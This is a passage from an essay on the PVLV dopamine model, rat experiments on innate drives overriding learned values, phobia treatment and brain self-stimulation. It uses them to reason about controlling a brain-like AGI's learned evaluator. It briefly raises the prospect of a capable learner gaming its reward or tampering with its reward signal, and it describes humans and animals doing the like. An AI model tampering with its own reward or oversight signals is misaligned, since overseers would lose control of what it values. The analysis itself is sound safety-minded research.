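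Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire slowly and steadily, with occasional bursts and pauses. When an experimenter plays a tone and then gives an animal juice, the neurons at first burst when the juice arrives. After training, they burst at the tone instead, and if no juice comes, they pause when it was due. This pattern looks so much like the error term in TD learning that TD became the standard account of it. In 2007, O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues offered an alternative in *PVLV*. They pointed out that simple versions of TD learning predict a burst that moves gradually back from the juice to the tone over many trials. Recordings hadn't reliably shown this, though researchers still disagreed about it.

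### Four parts, one of them hardwired

PVLV has two systems. The primary value system processes rewards as they arrive, and the learned value system processes the cues, such as the tone, that come before them. Each system has an excitatory part that raises dopamine and an inhibitory part that lowers it.

| Part | What it does | Hardwired or learned | Proposed location |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVe | Signals the reward arriving now | Hardwired | Lateral hypothalamus |
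| PVi | Expects the reward due now and cancels its burst | Learned | Patch-like neurons of the ventral striatum |
| LVe | Scores a cue by the reward that goes with it, and drives the burst at the cue | Learned | Central nucleus of the amygdala |
| LVi | Gradually damps the burst for a familiar cue | Learned, very slowly | Patch-like neurons of the ventral striatum |

In Byrnes's terms, PVe belongs to the steering subsystem, and the other three parts belong to the learning subsystem. LVe is the closest thing in the model to a learned evaluator.

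When the newcomer to town bites into a bun, the sugar activates PVe, which triggers a dopamine burst. After some visits, PVi predicts the sugar at the moment of the bite and cancels that burst. By then LVe has learned to respond to the bakery counter, so the burst comes when the newcomer sees the counter. PVi needs a timing signal to act at the right moment, and O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum provides it.

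LVi learns more slowly than LVe (the simulations use learning rates of 0.001 and 0.05), so it serves as a record of what a cue used to be worth. If a cue loses value, LVe drops first, the total goes negative, and dopamine dips. Without LVi, a rewarded cue would set off a full burst every time, even after its value had fallen, and the bursts would keep strengthening whatever action accompanied them.

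### The learning rules

PVi learns from the *primary error*, which is the reward that arrives minus the reward that PVi expected:

$$\delta_{pv} = PV_e - PV_i \qquad\qquad \Delta w_k = \varepsilon\,\delta_{pv}\,x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the activity of input $k$, such as the sight of the counter or the timing signal, $w_k$ is the weight PVi gives that input, and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published this rule in 1972 to explain conditioning. PVi applies it at every moment, so it also learns that no sugar arrives when the counter first comes into view.

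LVe can't learn at every moment. If it did, it would also learn that the first sight of the counter brings no sugar, and the burst at the counter would disappear. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore let it learn only when a reward is present or PVi expects one. They express this as a filter, $F$, with a threshold $\theta$:

$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } PV_e > \theta \text{ or } PV_i > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

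While the filter is open ($F = 1$), LVe adjusts its own weights:

$$\Delta w_k = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\,(PV_e - LV_e)\,x_k & \text{if } F = 1\\ 0 & \text{if } F = 0\end{cases}$$

LVe is trained toward $PV_e$, the reward itself. It doesn't bootstrap, because its target leaves out the next forecast, which TD learning would include. LVi follows the same rule at its slower rate, and the learned error is the difference between the two, $\delta_{lv} = LV_e - LV_i$.

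The filter also determines which error the dopamine neurons broadcast to the rest of the brain:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} \delta_{pv} & \text{if } F = 1\\ \delta_{lv} & \text{if } F = 0\end{cases}$$

O'Reilly and colleagues present this as the most transparent version. Their simulations use a variant that worked slightly better, in which $\delta_{lv}$ always contributes and $\delta_{pv}$ also contributes when the filter is open. The choice affects what the rest of the brain receives, but not how LVe learns.

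This arrangement is close to Byrnes's switch, except that LVe stops learning between rewards, whereas Byrnes's predictor trains on its own next output while the switch defers.

### The "final say" of real rewards

O'Reilly and colleagues claim that because of the filter, "actual reward outcomes have the final say" in everything the system learns to value. They explain that if LVe could train on the dopamine bursts it causes, the burst at the counter would strengthen LVe's response to the counter, making the next burst bigger, and so on until the weights reached their maximum. *Extinction*, the fading of a learned response after the reward stops, would then be practically impossible. For example, if each sight of the counter raised its value by 5%, a value of 0.1 would reach 1 after 48 sightings with no bun.

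They make the same criticism of a rival 1999 model by Joshua Brown, Daniel Bullock and Stephen Grossberg, in which the burst at a cue strengthens the connections that produced it. The connections for every rewarded cue would eventually reach maximum strength, so the system couldn't distinguish a cue that usually brings food from one that occasionally does. TD learning avoids this loop because it credits the burst at a cue to the moment before the cue appeared.

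The filter protects well against values that inflate themselves, but it is less good at lowering a value when the reward has gone.

### How a value can outlive its reward

When an expected bun doesn't come, PVe does nothing, just as it does at any other time without a bun. PVi registers that a bun was due, which is why the filter includes it. If only actual rewards opened the filter, LVe would never learn from a reward that failed to appear.

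But PVi is also learned, and its prediction of a bun fades over the same visits without one. Once PVi no longer predicts a bun, LVe stops learning and keeps whatever value it has left.

As a simplified example, suppose the bakery closes for good when PVi and LVe are both at 0.9. The filter's threshold is 0.2, and PVi learns at a rate of 0.2, so it loses a fifth of its value on each visit after that.

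| Visits without a bun | PVi | LVe, learning at 0.1 | LVe, learning at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

After the seventh visit, PVi is below the threshold and the filter closes. By then the faster LVe has almost reached zero. The slower one is at 0.43, nearly half its original value, and it stays there however many more times the newcomer finds the shutters down.

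O'Reilly and colleagues recognised this problem and say that LVe has to learn slightly faster than PVi, because otherwise PVi can extinguish first and leave LVe with some residual firing. Slowing both by the same factor doesn't help, because the outcome depends on the ratio of their learning rates. If both rates were ten times lower, at 0.02 and 0.01, the filter would close after 75 visits and LVe would be stuck at about 0.42.

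The published model uses a different scale, on which 0 means punishment, 0.5 means no reward and 1 means reward. An expectation of reward opens the filter only if it is above 0.8, which is 60% of the way from no reward to full reward. Taken at face value, this means the filter would close sooner than in this example, but the model's units also compete with one another, so the arithmetic doesn't apply exactly.

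A stranded value is also hard to correct later. If the bakery reopens, the next bun opens the filter but raises LVe. LVe would fall only if something else made PVi predict a reward while the newcomer was looking at the counter, and that reward then didn't come.

So the hardwired part has final control only when a reward arrives. When one doesn't, a learned part determines whether the event counts. Byrnes's enzyme circuit instead uses an innate timer in the steering subsystem for this. That works for digestion, where evolution could set a sensible limit in advance, but it is harder to see what fixed waiting time would suit a pension or a university degree.

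### Blocking, random delays and rare rewards

O'Reilly and colleagues tested PVLV on several standard findings about conditioning, including *blocking*, in which an animal that already expects a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it. They first trained the model for 50 rounds in which cue A brought a reward and cue B didn't. For another 50 rounds they added rewarded pairs, A with X and B with Y. When they then presented X and Y alone, X produced a much smaller dopamine response than Y. They attributed this to PVi, which had already cancelled the dopamine burst. Under their equations, however, LVe would produce blocking even without PVi, because A had brought LVe close to the value of the reward and left little error from which to learn about X.

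Blocking is efficient, but it means that credit can depend on which cue was learned first. If the smell of bread already has full value, an "open" sign that appears later gains almost none, even if the sign is the better predictor. The evaluator would predict every past reward correctly and still make a mistake the first time only one of the two cues is present.

O'Reilly and colleagues designed another pair of simulations to favour PVLV over TD learning. In the first, a random number of distracting events, up to 3, 6 or 12, came between the cue and the reward, and the chance of reward ranged from 10% to 100%. TD learning passes value back one step at a time, so it depends on a fairly regular sequence. It worked when delays were short and rewards were likely, but its response to the cue became unreliable as delays grew longer and rewards rarer. PVLV still learned with up to 12 distractors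 and a 10% chance of reward, because it only needs the cue to be active when the reward arrives.

In the second simulation, an A or a B determined whether X or Y would be rewarding for the next few events. PVLV again responded more steadily to the A or B than TD did.

The comparison between PVLV and TD is narrow. The TD model had no *eligibility traces*, the usual method for learning from a reward about events several steps earlier. O'Reilly and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and discounts for TD and reported the best ones, and they say they weren't trying to prove that no version of TD could do the task. They also kept the cue active in both models throughout the delay, which is the one condition PVLV requires.

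The filter that makes PVLV robust can also make it overrate rare rewards. Suppose a cue brings a reward of 1 on one occasion in ten, and PVi learns slowly enough to settle near the average of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, PVi never opens the filter, so LVe learns only when the reward comes, and its value climbs towards 1, ten times the average. LVe has then learned the size of the reward, but an agent choosing between plans also needs to account for how often it comes. On the published scale, this could happen even with a reward that comes half the time, because PVi would settle near 0.75, below the 0.8 needed to open the filter.

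### The price in foresight

Grounding LVe in real rewards limits how far ahead it can predict them. It can learn about a cue only if the cue is active when the reward arrives, either in front of the animal or in its working memory. LVe can therefore learn about the bus stop where the newcomer's trip began only if the newcomer still has it in mind while eating the bun. TD learning can pass value back from the bun to the bus stop, with no fixed limit on the number of steps between them.

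Psychologists study this with *second-order conditioning*. An animal first learns that cue X brings a reward. The experimenter then presents cue A before X, without the reward, and the animal often starts responding to A. LVe can't learn this response directly, because it doesn't train on the burst that X causes. O'Reilly and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding a simulated cortex in which the burst at X strengthened a link between A and X. Afterwards, A activated the representation of X, and LVe responded to X as usual.

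They acknowledge that this is probably not the main way it works in animals, which typically still respond to A after they have stopped responding to X. This suggests that the burst at X attaches a response directly to A. PVLV allows for this because the bursts that LVe causes train the rest of the brain, but the simulation didn't include that training.

PVLV predicts little or no conditioning beyond second order. O'Reilly and colleagues found no published report of third-order conditioning, and only a couple of works that mentioned it, which described the effect as weak or nonexistent. They treat this as support for their model. But a lack of published reports is weak evidence, and people clearly care about things many steps removed from any innate reward. In a PVLV-like brain, something other than LVe would have to make that possible.

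In O'Reilly's broader model of working memory, the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia learn to hold on to useful information, so a cue from long ago can still be active when the reward comes. But dopamine trains this memory system, and some of that dopamine comes from LVe's own bursts. The filter protects LVe, but not the habits, associations and memory strategies that LVe's bursts train, and those can persist after LVe has changed its evaluation.

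A designer can prevent the divergence that bootstrapping can cause by training the evaluator only on real rewards, but the evaluator then learns only about what is perceived or held in mind when a reward arrives. Letting learned values train other learned values allows the evaluator to learn about more than that, but brings back the risk of divergence.

### What changed in 2010 and 2020

*Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2010) keeps both the filter and the rule that LVe trains on reward itself. It adds a third source of dopamine, novelty value, which makes any new stimulus trigger a burst that fades as the stimulus becomes familiar. This bonus encourages the system to hold new things in working memory in case they turn out to matter. The paper also proposes that the lateral habenula, a small brain structure, produces the dopamine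 pause when an expected reward doesn't come.

Their version addresses a question the first left open, which is why dopamine bursts at a cue don't train the amygdala even though dopamine neurons connect densely to it. Hazy and colleagues considered three answers. The burst might come too late, because a connection has to be active for some minimum time before dopamine can change it. Inhibitory neurons within the amygdala might block the effect. Or the reward signal itself might drive this learning, with dopamine playing no part. They favoured the first answer, citing evidence that a cue generally has to precede a reward by a fraction of a second for conditioning to work, but they say their equations are closest to the third.

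In 2010 and 2012, members of the group also published separate models of the orbitofrontal cortex, which they think maintains a goal between the cue and the reward. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) presents the most extensive revision of PVLV. The revised model has separate channels for four kinds of reward and four kinds of punishment, divides the amygdala into several parts, and reproduces findings from a dozen sets of simulations.

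The main change affecting control is that the 2020 version replaces the filter on amygdala learning with a timing rule. Learning at each step depends on which inputs were active 100 milliseconds earlier, so the dopamine burst at a cue comes too soon to strengthen the response to that same cue. This prevents the runaway loop, but it also allows the burst at one cue to train the response to an earlier cue, which is a loose form of bootstrapping. Mollick and colleagues welcome this because it lets the amygdala support second-order conditioning, as experiments on rats suggest it does. The claim that real rewards ultimately control learning therefore fits the 2007 and 2010 versions better than the 2020 one.

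The 2020 model also changes how extinction works. The original LVe unlearned its value, but the new model leaves most of the old value in place and trains a second set of cells to oppose it. This explains why animals relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, and the simulation reproduced the faster relearning. The opposing cells also take the surroundings into account, so when Mollick and colleagues extinguished a response in one setting and tested it in another, it came back. They built the model this way because extinguished responses also return in animals when the setting changes.

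An engineer who copied this design would get an evaluator in which a missing reward suppresses an old value without erasing it. The value would look corrected in the setting where the correction took place but could return in another. Mollick and colleagues also say that the primary value system has to learn more slowly than the learned value system, or it will cut off learning in the amygdala too early.

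Some results improved. In a simulation of uncertain rewards, the burst at the cue roughly matched the average reward, so the new model avoids the bias towards rare rewards that the filter can cause. Blocking became partial, as in recordings from monkeys.

In the simulation of second-order conditioning, an earlier cue is followed by a familiar one but never by a reward, so it predicts that no reward is coming. Animals first respond to the earlier cue as if it were good and, with enough training, come to treat it as bad. In the model, the cue acquired a positive value if it ended before the reward was due. Its value became negative when Mollick and colleagues kept the cue active until the reward failed to appear, because the model could correct the value only if the cue was still represented at that moment.

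### From dopamine recordings to a more capable learner

Dopamine recordings constrain these models. Mollick and colleagues say that the anatomy and the range of findings left them few major choices. But the recordings don't clearly show whether the brain grounds its evaluations in real rewards or bootstraps them. Hazy and colleagues accept that TD learning with long eligibility traces makes many of the same predictions as PVLV, and O'Reilly's group itself moved some way towards bootstrapping as it took in more data. Two learning rules can fit the same bursts and pauses in dopamine firing and still fail in different ways in a larger system.

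The simulated experiments are also much simpler than an AGI's situation. They are Pavlovian, so the reward doesn't depend on what the animal does. The model can't find an unintended way to earn a reward or interfere with PVe, whose value the researchers set directly. The simulations therefore bear on the first test of control, whether the evaluator keeps tracking the reward, but don't test for gaming or tampering. Even the first test is easy here, because each cue usually has its own input unit, and the researchers supply the timing signals and keep cues active when the task calls for memory. A capable learner would have to form its own concepts and score plans it had never tried.

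Greater capability could make the stranded-value problem worse. In the 2007 model, PVi's expectation falls a little with each missing reward, and LVe is corrected along the way. A person who reads a notice on the bakery door stops expecting buns immediately. If PVi could learn from the notice and LVe couldn't, the filter would close before LVe was corrected at all, and the counter would keep its value of 0.9. People who read such notices do usually lose interest in the shop, so the brain presumably has some way to update its evaluations from what they read. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex can influence the PVLV system from above in roughly this way, but that region is outside the core model, and the filter doesn't govern what it learns.

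## Laboratory and clinical evidence on innate signals overriding learned values

In the dopamine models, an evaluation changes when a reward arrives or fails to arrive. Animals can sometimes revise an evaluation before either happens. An animal may suddenly develop a bodily need for something it has learned to avoid, or lose its need for something it has learned to seek. Experimenters can cause either change and observe whether the animal still acts on the old value.

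### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats to dislike a metal lever. Each time the lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a sound, a tube then delivered 9% salt water into the rat's mouth. Rats won't normally drink water this salty, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did. They soon turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

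After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers came out again, this time without any liquid. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, even though they had only ever found the taste of strong salt disgusting. They sniffed and nibbled the lever and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They approached the sugar lever about as much as before and continued to ignore the third lever.

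Robinson and Berridge also scored the rats' facial reactions in slow motion. While the salt lever was out, before any salt had arrived, over 80% of the rats made the tongue movements of a rat enjoying a taste. Later that day, the salt produced about 40 times as many of these reactions as on any earlier day. Tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive, so the rats seem to have had nothing left to learn about it. Five days later, with their sodium restored, they had lost much of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since.

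The researchers also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after heavy activity, in another 21 rats divided among four conditions. The salt lever and the sodium shortage together raised Fos most in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, where one area showed a 1,700% increase over normal rats. The shortage alone had smaller effects. Byrnes counts the striatum as part of the learning subsystem, so these measurements show that the learning subsystem took part in the new attraction, but they don't show where it began.

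Other recordings show that the dopamine response to the taste of salt reverses. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), rats' dopamine neurons fired below their resting rate when the animals tasted salt in normal conditions. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch* (Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that as depleted rats took in enough salt, their dopamine response dropped sharply, just before their behaviour changed.

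### What could explain the switch

Under ordinary TD learning, the rats would have kept avoiding the lever until they had tasted salt in the new state, so something else must have supplied the new value.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem changed the rats' response to the lever. He separates the predictor of how good things are overall, the valence predictor, from the many small predictors of bodily events, such as tasting salt or salivating. On his account, the lever made the rats' predictors forecast salt on both days, but the steering subsystem's response to that forecast changed because it contains an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks sodium. The innate circuit could therefore override a value learned over dozens of bad experiences as soon as the forecast arrived.

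Robinson and Berridge favour a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. It combines a cue's learned value $r$ with a factor $\kappa$ for the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. Leaving out later rewards, the cue's pull is

$$\tilde V = r + \log \kappa$$

In the state the animal learned in, $\kappa = 1$ and the logarithm is zero. If $r = -2$ and the sodium shortage raises $\kappa$ to 55, the pull becomes about +2. But the same $\kappa$ would give a cue with no learned value a pull of 4, and the rats still ignored the third lever. So $\kappa$ has to depend on what the cue predicts. Robinson and Berridge accept this and say that the rats must have used a sensory memory of saltiness.

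Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, build that dependence into the evaluator. Their model learns a separate forecast $V_i$ for each kind of reward and weights each one by the current need for it, $m_i$:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

If the lever predicts one unit of salt, changing the weight on salt from −2 to +2 also changes the lever's value from −2 to +2, without any new learning. In simulation, the model reproduced the rats' switch, while a TD learner kept avoiding the salt lever. Millidge and colleagues had to assume that the brain has a hardwired channel for salt, much as Byrnes does.

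Another common explanation is that the rats planned. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, contrast stored values, built up from past experience, with predictions that an animal works out afresh from a model of its environment. A rat could use a learned model to predict that salt would follow the lever, but not that the salt would now taste good, since it had never experienced this. Byrnes objects that the term "model-based" lumps together a learned picture of the world and an innate rule about salt, which differ in origin and in location in the brain.

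Although their authors disagree, these accounts all hold that the rat has learned that the lever means salt, and that something unlearned makes salt attractive. Byrnes offers an alternative that needs no override. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, and their feed must have tasted slightly salty, so the valence predictor might have learned a general rule from those experiences. He thinks this explanation is less likely but worth checking. It would require a few faint experiences to outweigh at least 50 vivid ones with that lever.

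The experiment is good evidence that an innate signal can override a strong learned value in a whole mammalian brain. But it tested only a need that rats evolved to meet, a taste that the brainstem can detect, and a cue that came seconds before the taste. The rats also had neither the means nor a reason to change their own sodium signals.

### When the rats fail to adjust

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine got the opposite result in a slightly different experiment, which Byrnes describes. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

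In Byrnes's terms, the steering subsystem had the rule that drinking is good when thirsty, and the learning subsystem had learned that the lever brought a drink. That information never reached the steering subsystem in a usable form. He suggests this is mainly because forecasts of bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to the drinking place and push open a flap. The valence predictor forecasts much further ahead, but it relies on past experience, which did not include sugar water during thirst.

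Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry, and were then tested when full, kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to the food. This is some evidence that the innate signal took effect only near the end of the sequence. The smell of food at the flap could have produced the same result, but a more careful experiment in 1995 confirmed that prior experience mattered more for pressing the lever than for opening the flap.

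The kind of need seems to matter less. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that rats newly short of sodium have also failed to favour actions that bring salt. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, each cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. A lever opened the salt door for some rats and the water door for others, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. After the rats became short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Both pressed more than they would have without the shortage, and rats that had tasted more salt in that cage pressed more. Byrnes infers that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, so the steering subsystem encouraged whatever they thought of doing next, and the lever was the obvious thing to try. If he is right, the override worked, but for half the rats it reinforced an action that had nothing to do with salt.

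Dickinson gives an example from his own holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he came close enough to see it, and gagged when he put it in his mouth. After that, presumably, just the idea of watermelon would have put him off.

This last step led Byrnes to add a correction in January 2026. A distant thought of watermelon would now make Dickinson feel sick, so some human forecasts of bodily events must reach further than Byrnes had allowed. He also suspects that the limit is tighter in rats than in monkeys or people. That would favour large learning subsystems, because a better forecaster gives the fixed circuit earlier information about coming events. Experiments on rats alone can't establish this difference between species, since they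 test only one size of brain.

### Satiety and cues at one remove

Feeding an animal until it is full lowers the value of food. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues taught rats that a five-second tone meant a food pellet and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In the main comparison, which included 14 rats, the tone triggered less dopamine release after half an hour of free feeding. The drop appeared in the first few presentations of the tone, before the rats had received another pellet. A half-hour wait without food had no such effect.

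Their other results fit this account less well. Satiety didn't reduce the dopamine response to the pellet itself, and after a few more pairings of tone and pellet, the response to the tone returned to its old level even though the rats were still full. The intact response to the pellet may have retrained the tone's forecast of food, which satiety had lowered. It also made no difference whether the rats had filled up on the same pellets or on ordinary feed, which suggests a general loss of appetite more than a lower value placed on the pellets in particular.

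In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light means food, and a tone then gains value by being paired with the light. When the food later loses its value, animals stop responding to the light but continue to respond to the tone. Grossberg, Bullock and Dranias (2007), in *Neural Dynamics Underlying Impaired Autonomic and Conditioned Responses*, state the general rule that a cue's value adjusts automatically to hunger and satiety only if the animal has experienced the cue directly with food.

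Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* that the order of training affects whether lowering the value of food weakens an animal's response to a tone. If the animal learns that the tone precedes a light before it learns that the light means food, lowering the food's value weakens its response to both. If the light already has value when the tone is introduced, the tone seems to acquire the motivational state that the light evokes, without a link to the particular food. An innate rule such as "food is worth less when full" then cannot lower the tone's value.

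The tone's learned value does not always outlast the light's. The two values stay tied if the cues appear together or belong to the same sense. The tone also loses its value with enough training, because it comes to mean that no food is coming. In one experiment on rats, a hundred pairings had this effect whether the two cues overlapped or followed one another.

These results also distinguish Byrnes's account from the simplest version of Reward Bases. In that model, the tone would acquire the light's forecast of food, and a drop in the need for food would reduce the value of the tone and the light at once. Byrnes separates forecasts of bodily events from forecasts of value, so in his account a forecast of value can persist without a forecast of a bodily event.

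Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, cites an experiment in which rats learned that a light meant sugar water and then became ill after drinking it. They still pressed a lever that did nothing except turn on the light. Rigoli argues that the light had become an end in itself. If so, learning can add new goals alongside the innate ones, and the reward circuit no longer determines everything the animal works for. But the experiment shows only that the light kept its value through the test, not that it would keep that value after months without a pleasant drink.

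### Values that return

Extinction appears to give the innate signal the last word, but psychologists have found several ways to bring an extinguished response back.

In *renewal*, the response returns when the place changes. Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported in 1979 that rats that had lost their fear of a cue in one chamber showed it again in the chamber where they had first received shocks with the cue. In *reinstatement*, the response returns after the original outcome occurs without the cue. Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth found in 1975 that a few shocks alone revived an extinguished fear. *Rapid reacquisition* is the faster relearning that the 2020 version of PVLV reproduced.

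Such persistence is often sensible, because a cue that predicted danger in one chamber may still predict it there, and a new shock is evidence that shocks have resumed.

Animals also differ in how easily they give up a value. When a lever signals food elsewhere in the cage, some rats (sign-trackers) approach and gnaw the lever, while others (goal-trackers) go to where the food will appear. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, paired the sugar reward with illness while the lever was absent. Afterwards, the rats were more attracted to the lever, but their visits to the food site were not resistant to the devaluation.

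In the Dead Sea salt experiment, by contrast, sign-trackers and goal-trackers switched alike. But Robinson and Berridge had classified only about nine of their twelve rats beforehand, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The tasks also differed, because the sodium shortage made an unattractive lever appealing, while the illness should have removed the appeal of an attractive one. An innate signal can create a desire at once but may take longer to remove one. If two animals of the same species, with much the same innate circuits, can respond so differently to the same loss of value, the outcome depends on more than the circuit's design.

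### Phobias and the ladder

In a phobia, a learned prediction of fear causes the fear. A person who expects to be terrified by a dog becomes terrified on seeing one, and the terror then seems to confirm that dogs are dangerous. Leaving early makes the phobia worse because the person never finds out what would have happened. Byrnes's override circuit would likewise produce the reaction the predictor forecasts while it defers to the predictor.

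Byrnes illustrates a way out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* with a story from *Feeling Great*, by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for *Brigadoon* but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher put a 12-foot ladder in the middle of the stage, with nothing nearby to hold on to, and told him to stand at the top until the fear went away. Burns climbed up and panicked. When he asked what he should do or think, the teacher told him just to stand there. He was still panicking after ten minutes, but a few minutes later the fear suddenly vanished, and from then on he loved working on ladders.

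According to Byrnes, the predictors in Burns's amygdala signaled fear at full strength the whole time. Eventually a fixed circuit in the brainstem responded to the absence of harm and the energy the alarm was using. It forced his heart rate and stress hormones back to normal, and the mismatch retrained the predictors. Byrnes calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believes it. Nobody measured Burns's heart rate or hormones, and the story is one man's memory of his schooldays. The learned part could also have corrected itself, because every minute without a fall was evidence against the danger.

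The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a different explanation in *Trapped Priors As A Basic Problem Of Rationality* (2021). In his account, the brain combines sensory information with what it already expects, its *prior*, and people experience only the mixture. If someone expects strongly enough that dogs are dangerous, meeting a friendly dog feels frightening. The brain then learns from the frightening experience instead of from the dog's harmless behaviour, and the prior stays the same or grows stronger. Alexander calls such a prior trapped. He thinks treatment works by starting with something mild enough for the evidence of safety to affect what the patient experiences.

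The two accounts differ over what should happen at the top of the ladder. Alexander's account gives a reason to expect such an intense experience to leave the fear in place, so Burns's sudden recovery is hard for it to explain. Byrnes's account allows an intense experience to work if the person stays long enough for the override. It also implies that the fear should hold steady and then drop, and that the drop causes the learning. The clinical evidence is unfavourable on that last point. Michelle Craske and colleagues concluded in a 2008 review that how much fear falls during a session is a poor predictor of how well the patient does later.

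Exposure therapy, in which people deliberately face what they fear, works for many of them. In 2008, Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues combined 33 randomised studies of treatments for specific phobias. Exposure beat no treatment by about 1.05 standard deviations, which puts the average treated person ahead of roughly 85% of untreated people. Its advantage over placebo treatments was about 0.48 standard deviations, so part of the benefit comes from simply being in treatment. In a 1989 study without a comparison group, Lars-Göran Öst reported that 18 of 20 patients were much improved or fully recovered after a single session averaging about two hours, and that the gains lasted about four years.

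Those figures show that a few hours of contrary experience can undo a fear that has lasted for years. They don't show whether a brainstem override, a weakened prior or ordinary learning caused the improvement, since all three predict it. Renewal also occurs in patients. Jayson Mystkowski, Craske and Aileen Echiverri found in 2002 that people treated for a fear of spiders regained more of it if their follow-up test was in a different place from their treatment.

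Even on Byrnes's reading, the innate circuit didn't correct Burns's fear by itself. The fear made him want to climb down, which would have ended the lesson before the override came. He stayed because he wanted to join the stage crew and his teacher told him to wait, and both reasons depended on things he had learned.

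## How people influence the inputs to their own innate drives

Burns stayed on the ladder and so controlled what his innate circuits sensed. People influence their own circuits deliberately and on a large scale, often in ways that defeat the purpose a drive evolved for. Human behavior is the best available example of how a capable learned system can influence the small innate one it operates alongside.

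| Method | What changes | Who usually decides | What the drive evolved to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | A current stands in for the reward signal | Researchers or doctors, though the patient may hold the button | Whatever the natural reward marked |
| Addictive drug | Dopamine and opioid signals | The user, at least at first | Whatever the natural reward marked |
| Non-caloric sweetener | Sweet taste without the sugar | The consumer and the food company | Energy |
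| GLP-1 drug | The signal of fullness | The patient and a doctor | Enough food to survive a shortage |
| Contraception | The link between sex and pregnancy | The couple, often the woman | Offspring |

### Electrodes in the brain

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on a brief current. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. Later experimenters stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will jump hurdles uphill for this current, endure shocks from an electrified grid, or press a lever for 24 hours or more until they collapse. The paper includes an unpublished account of macaques that wouldn't let go of the device that delivered the current. A mechanic at the air-force base where the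 experiment took place pulled it away with a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear.

Current delivered through an electrode in the brain bypasses every sensor, so the reward can be high while the body is starving. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press for either food or current, and some with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current until they died. The amount of access matters, because rats that could stimulate themselves around the clock in a 1964 experiment by Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer kept pressing for weeks but also ate and slept.

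There are only a few human cases. The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported in 1972 that a young man called B-19 used a button to stimulate his own brain 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation, and his work is notorious for its ethics and weak controls. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

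Other patients have shown more restraint. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a man who felt ecstatic at a high setting, found it too much and chose a lower one. People also use electrodes to weaken a craving. *Error-Related Activity in Striatal Local Field Potentials and Medial Frontal Cortex* describes four men with severe opioid addiction who agreed to have electrodes implanted in the nucleus accumbens as a treatment. All these patients were ill, and they are too few to show what most people would do with such a button.

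### Addictive drugs

Drugs act chemically on much of the same circuitry. Cocaine blocks the removal of dopamine, nicotine excites the neurons that release it, and opioids suppress the cells that inhibit those neurons. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin strengthens rats' self-stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus. Morphine does too, and its effect persisted through several weeks of rising doses.

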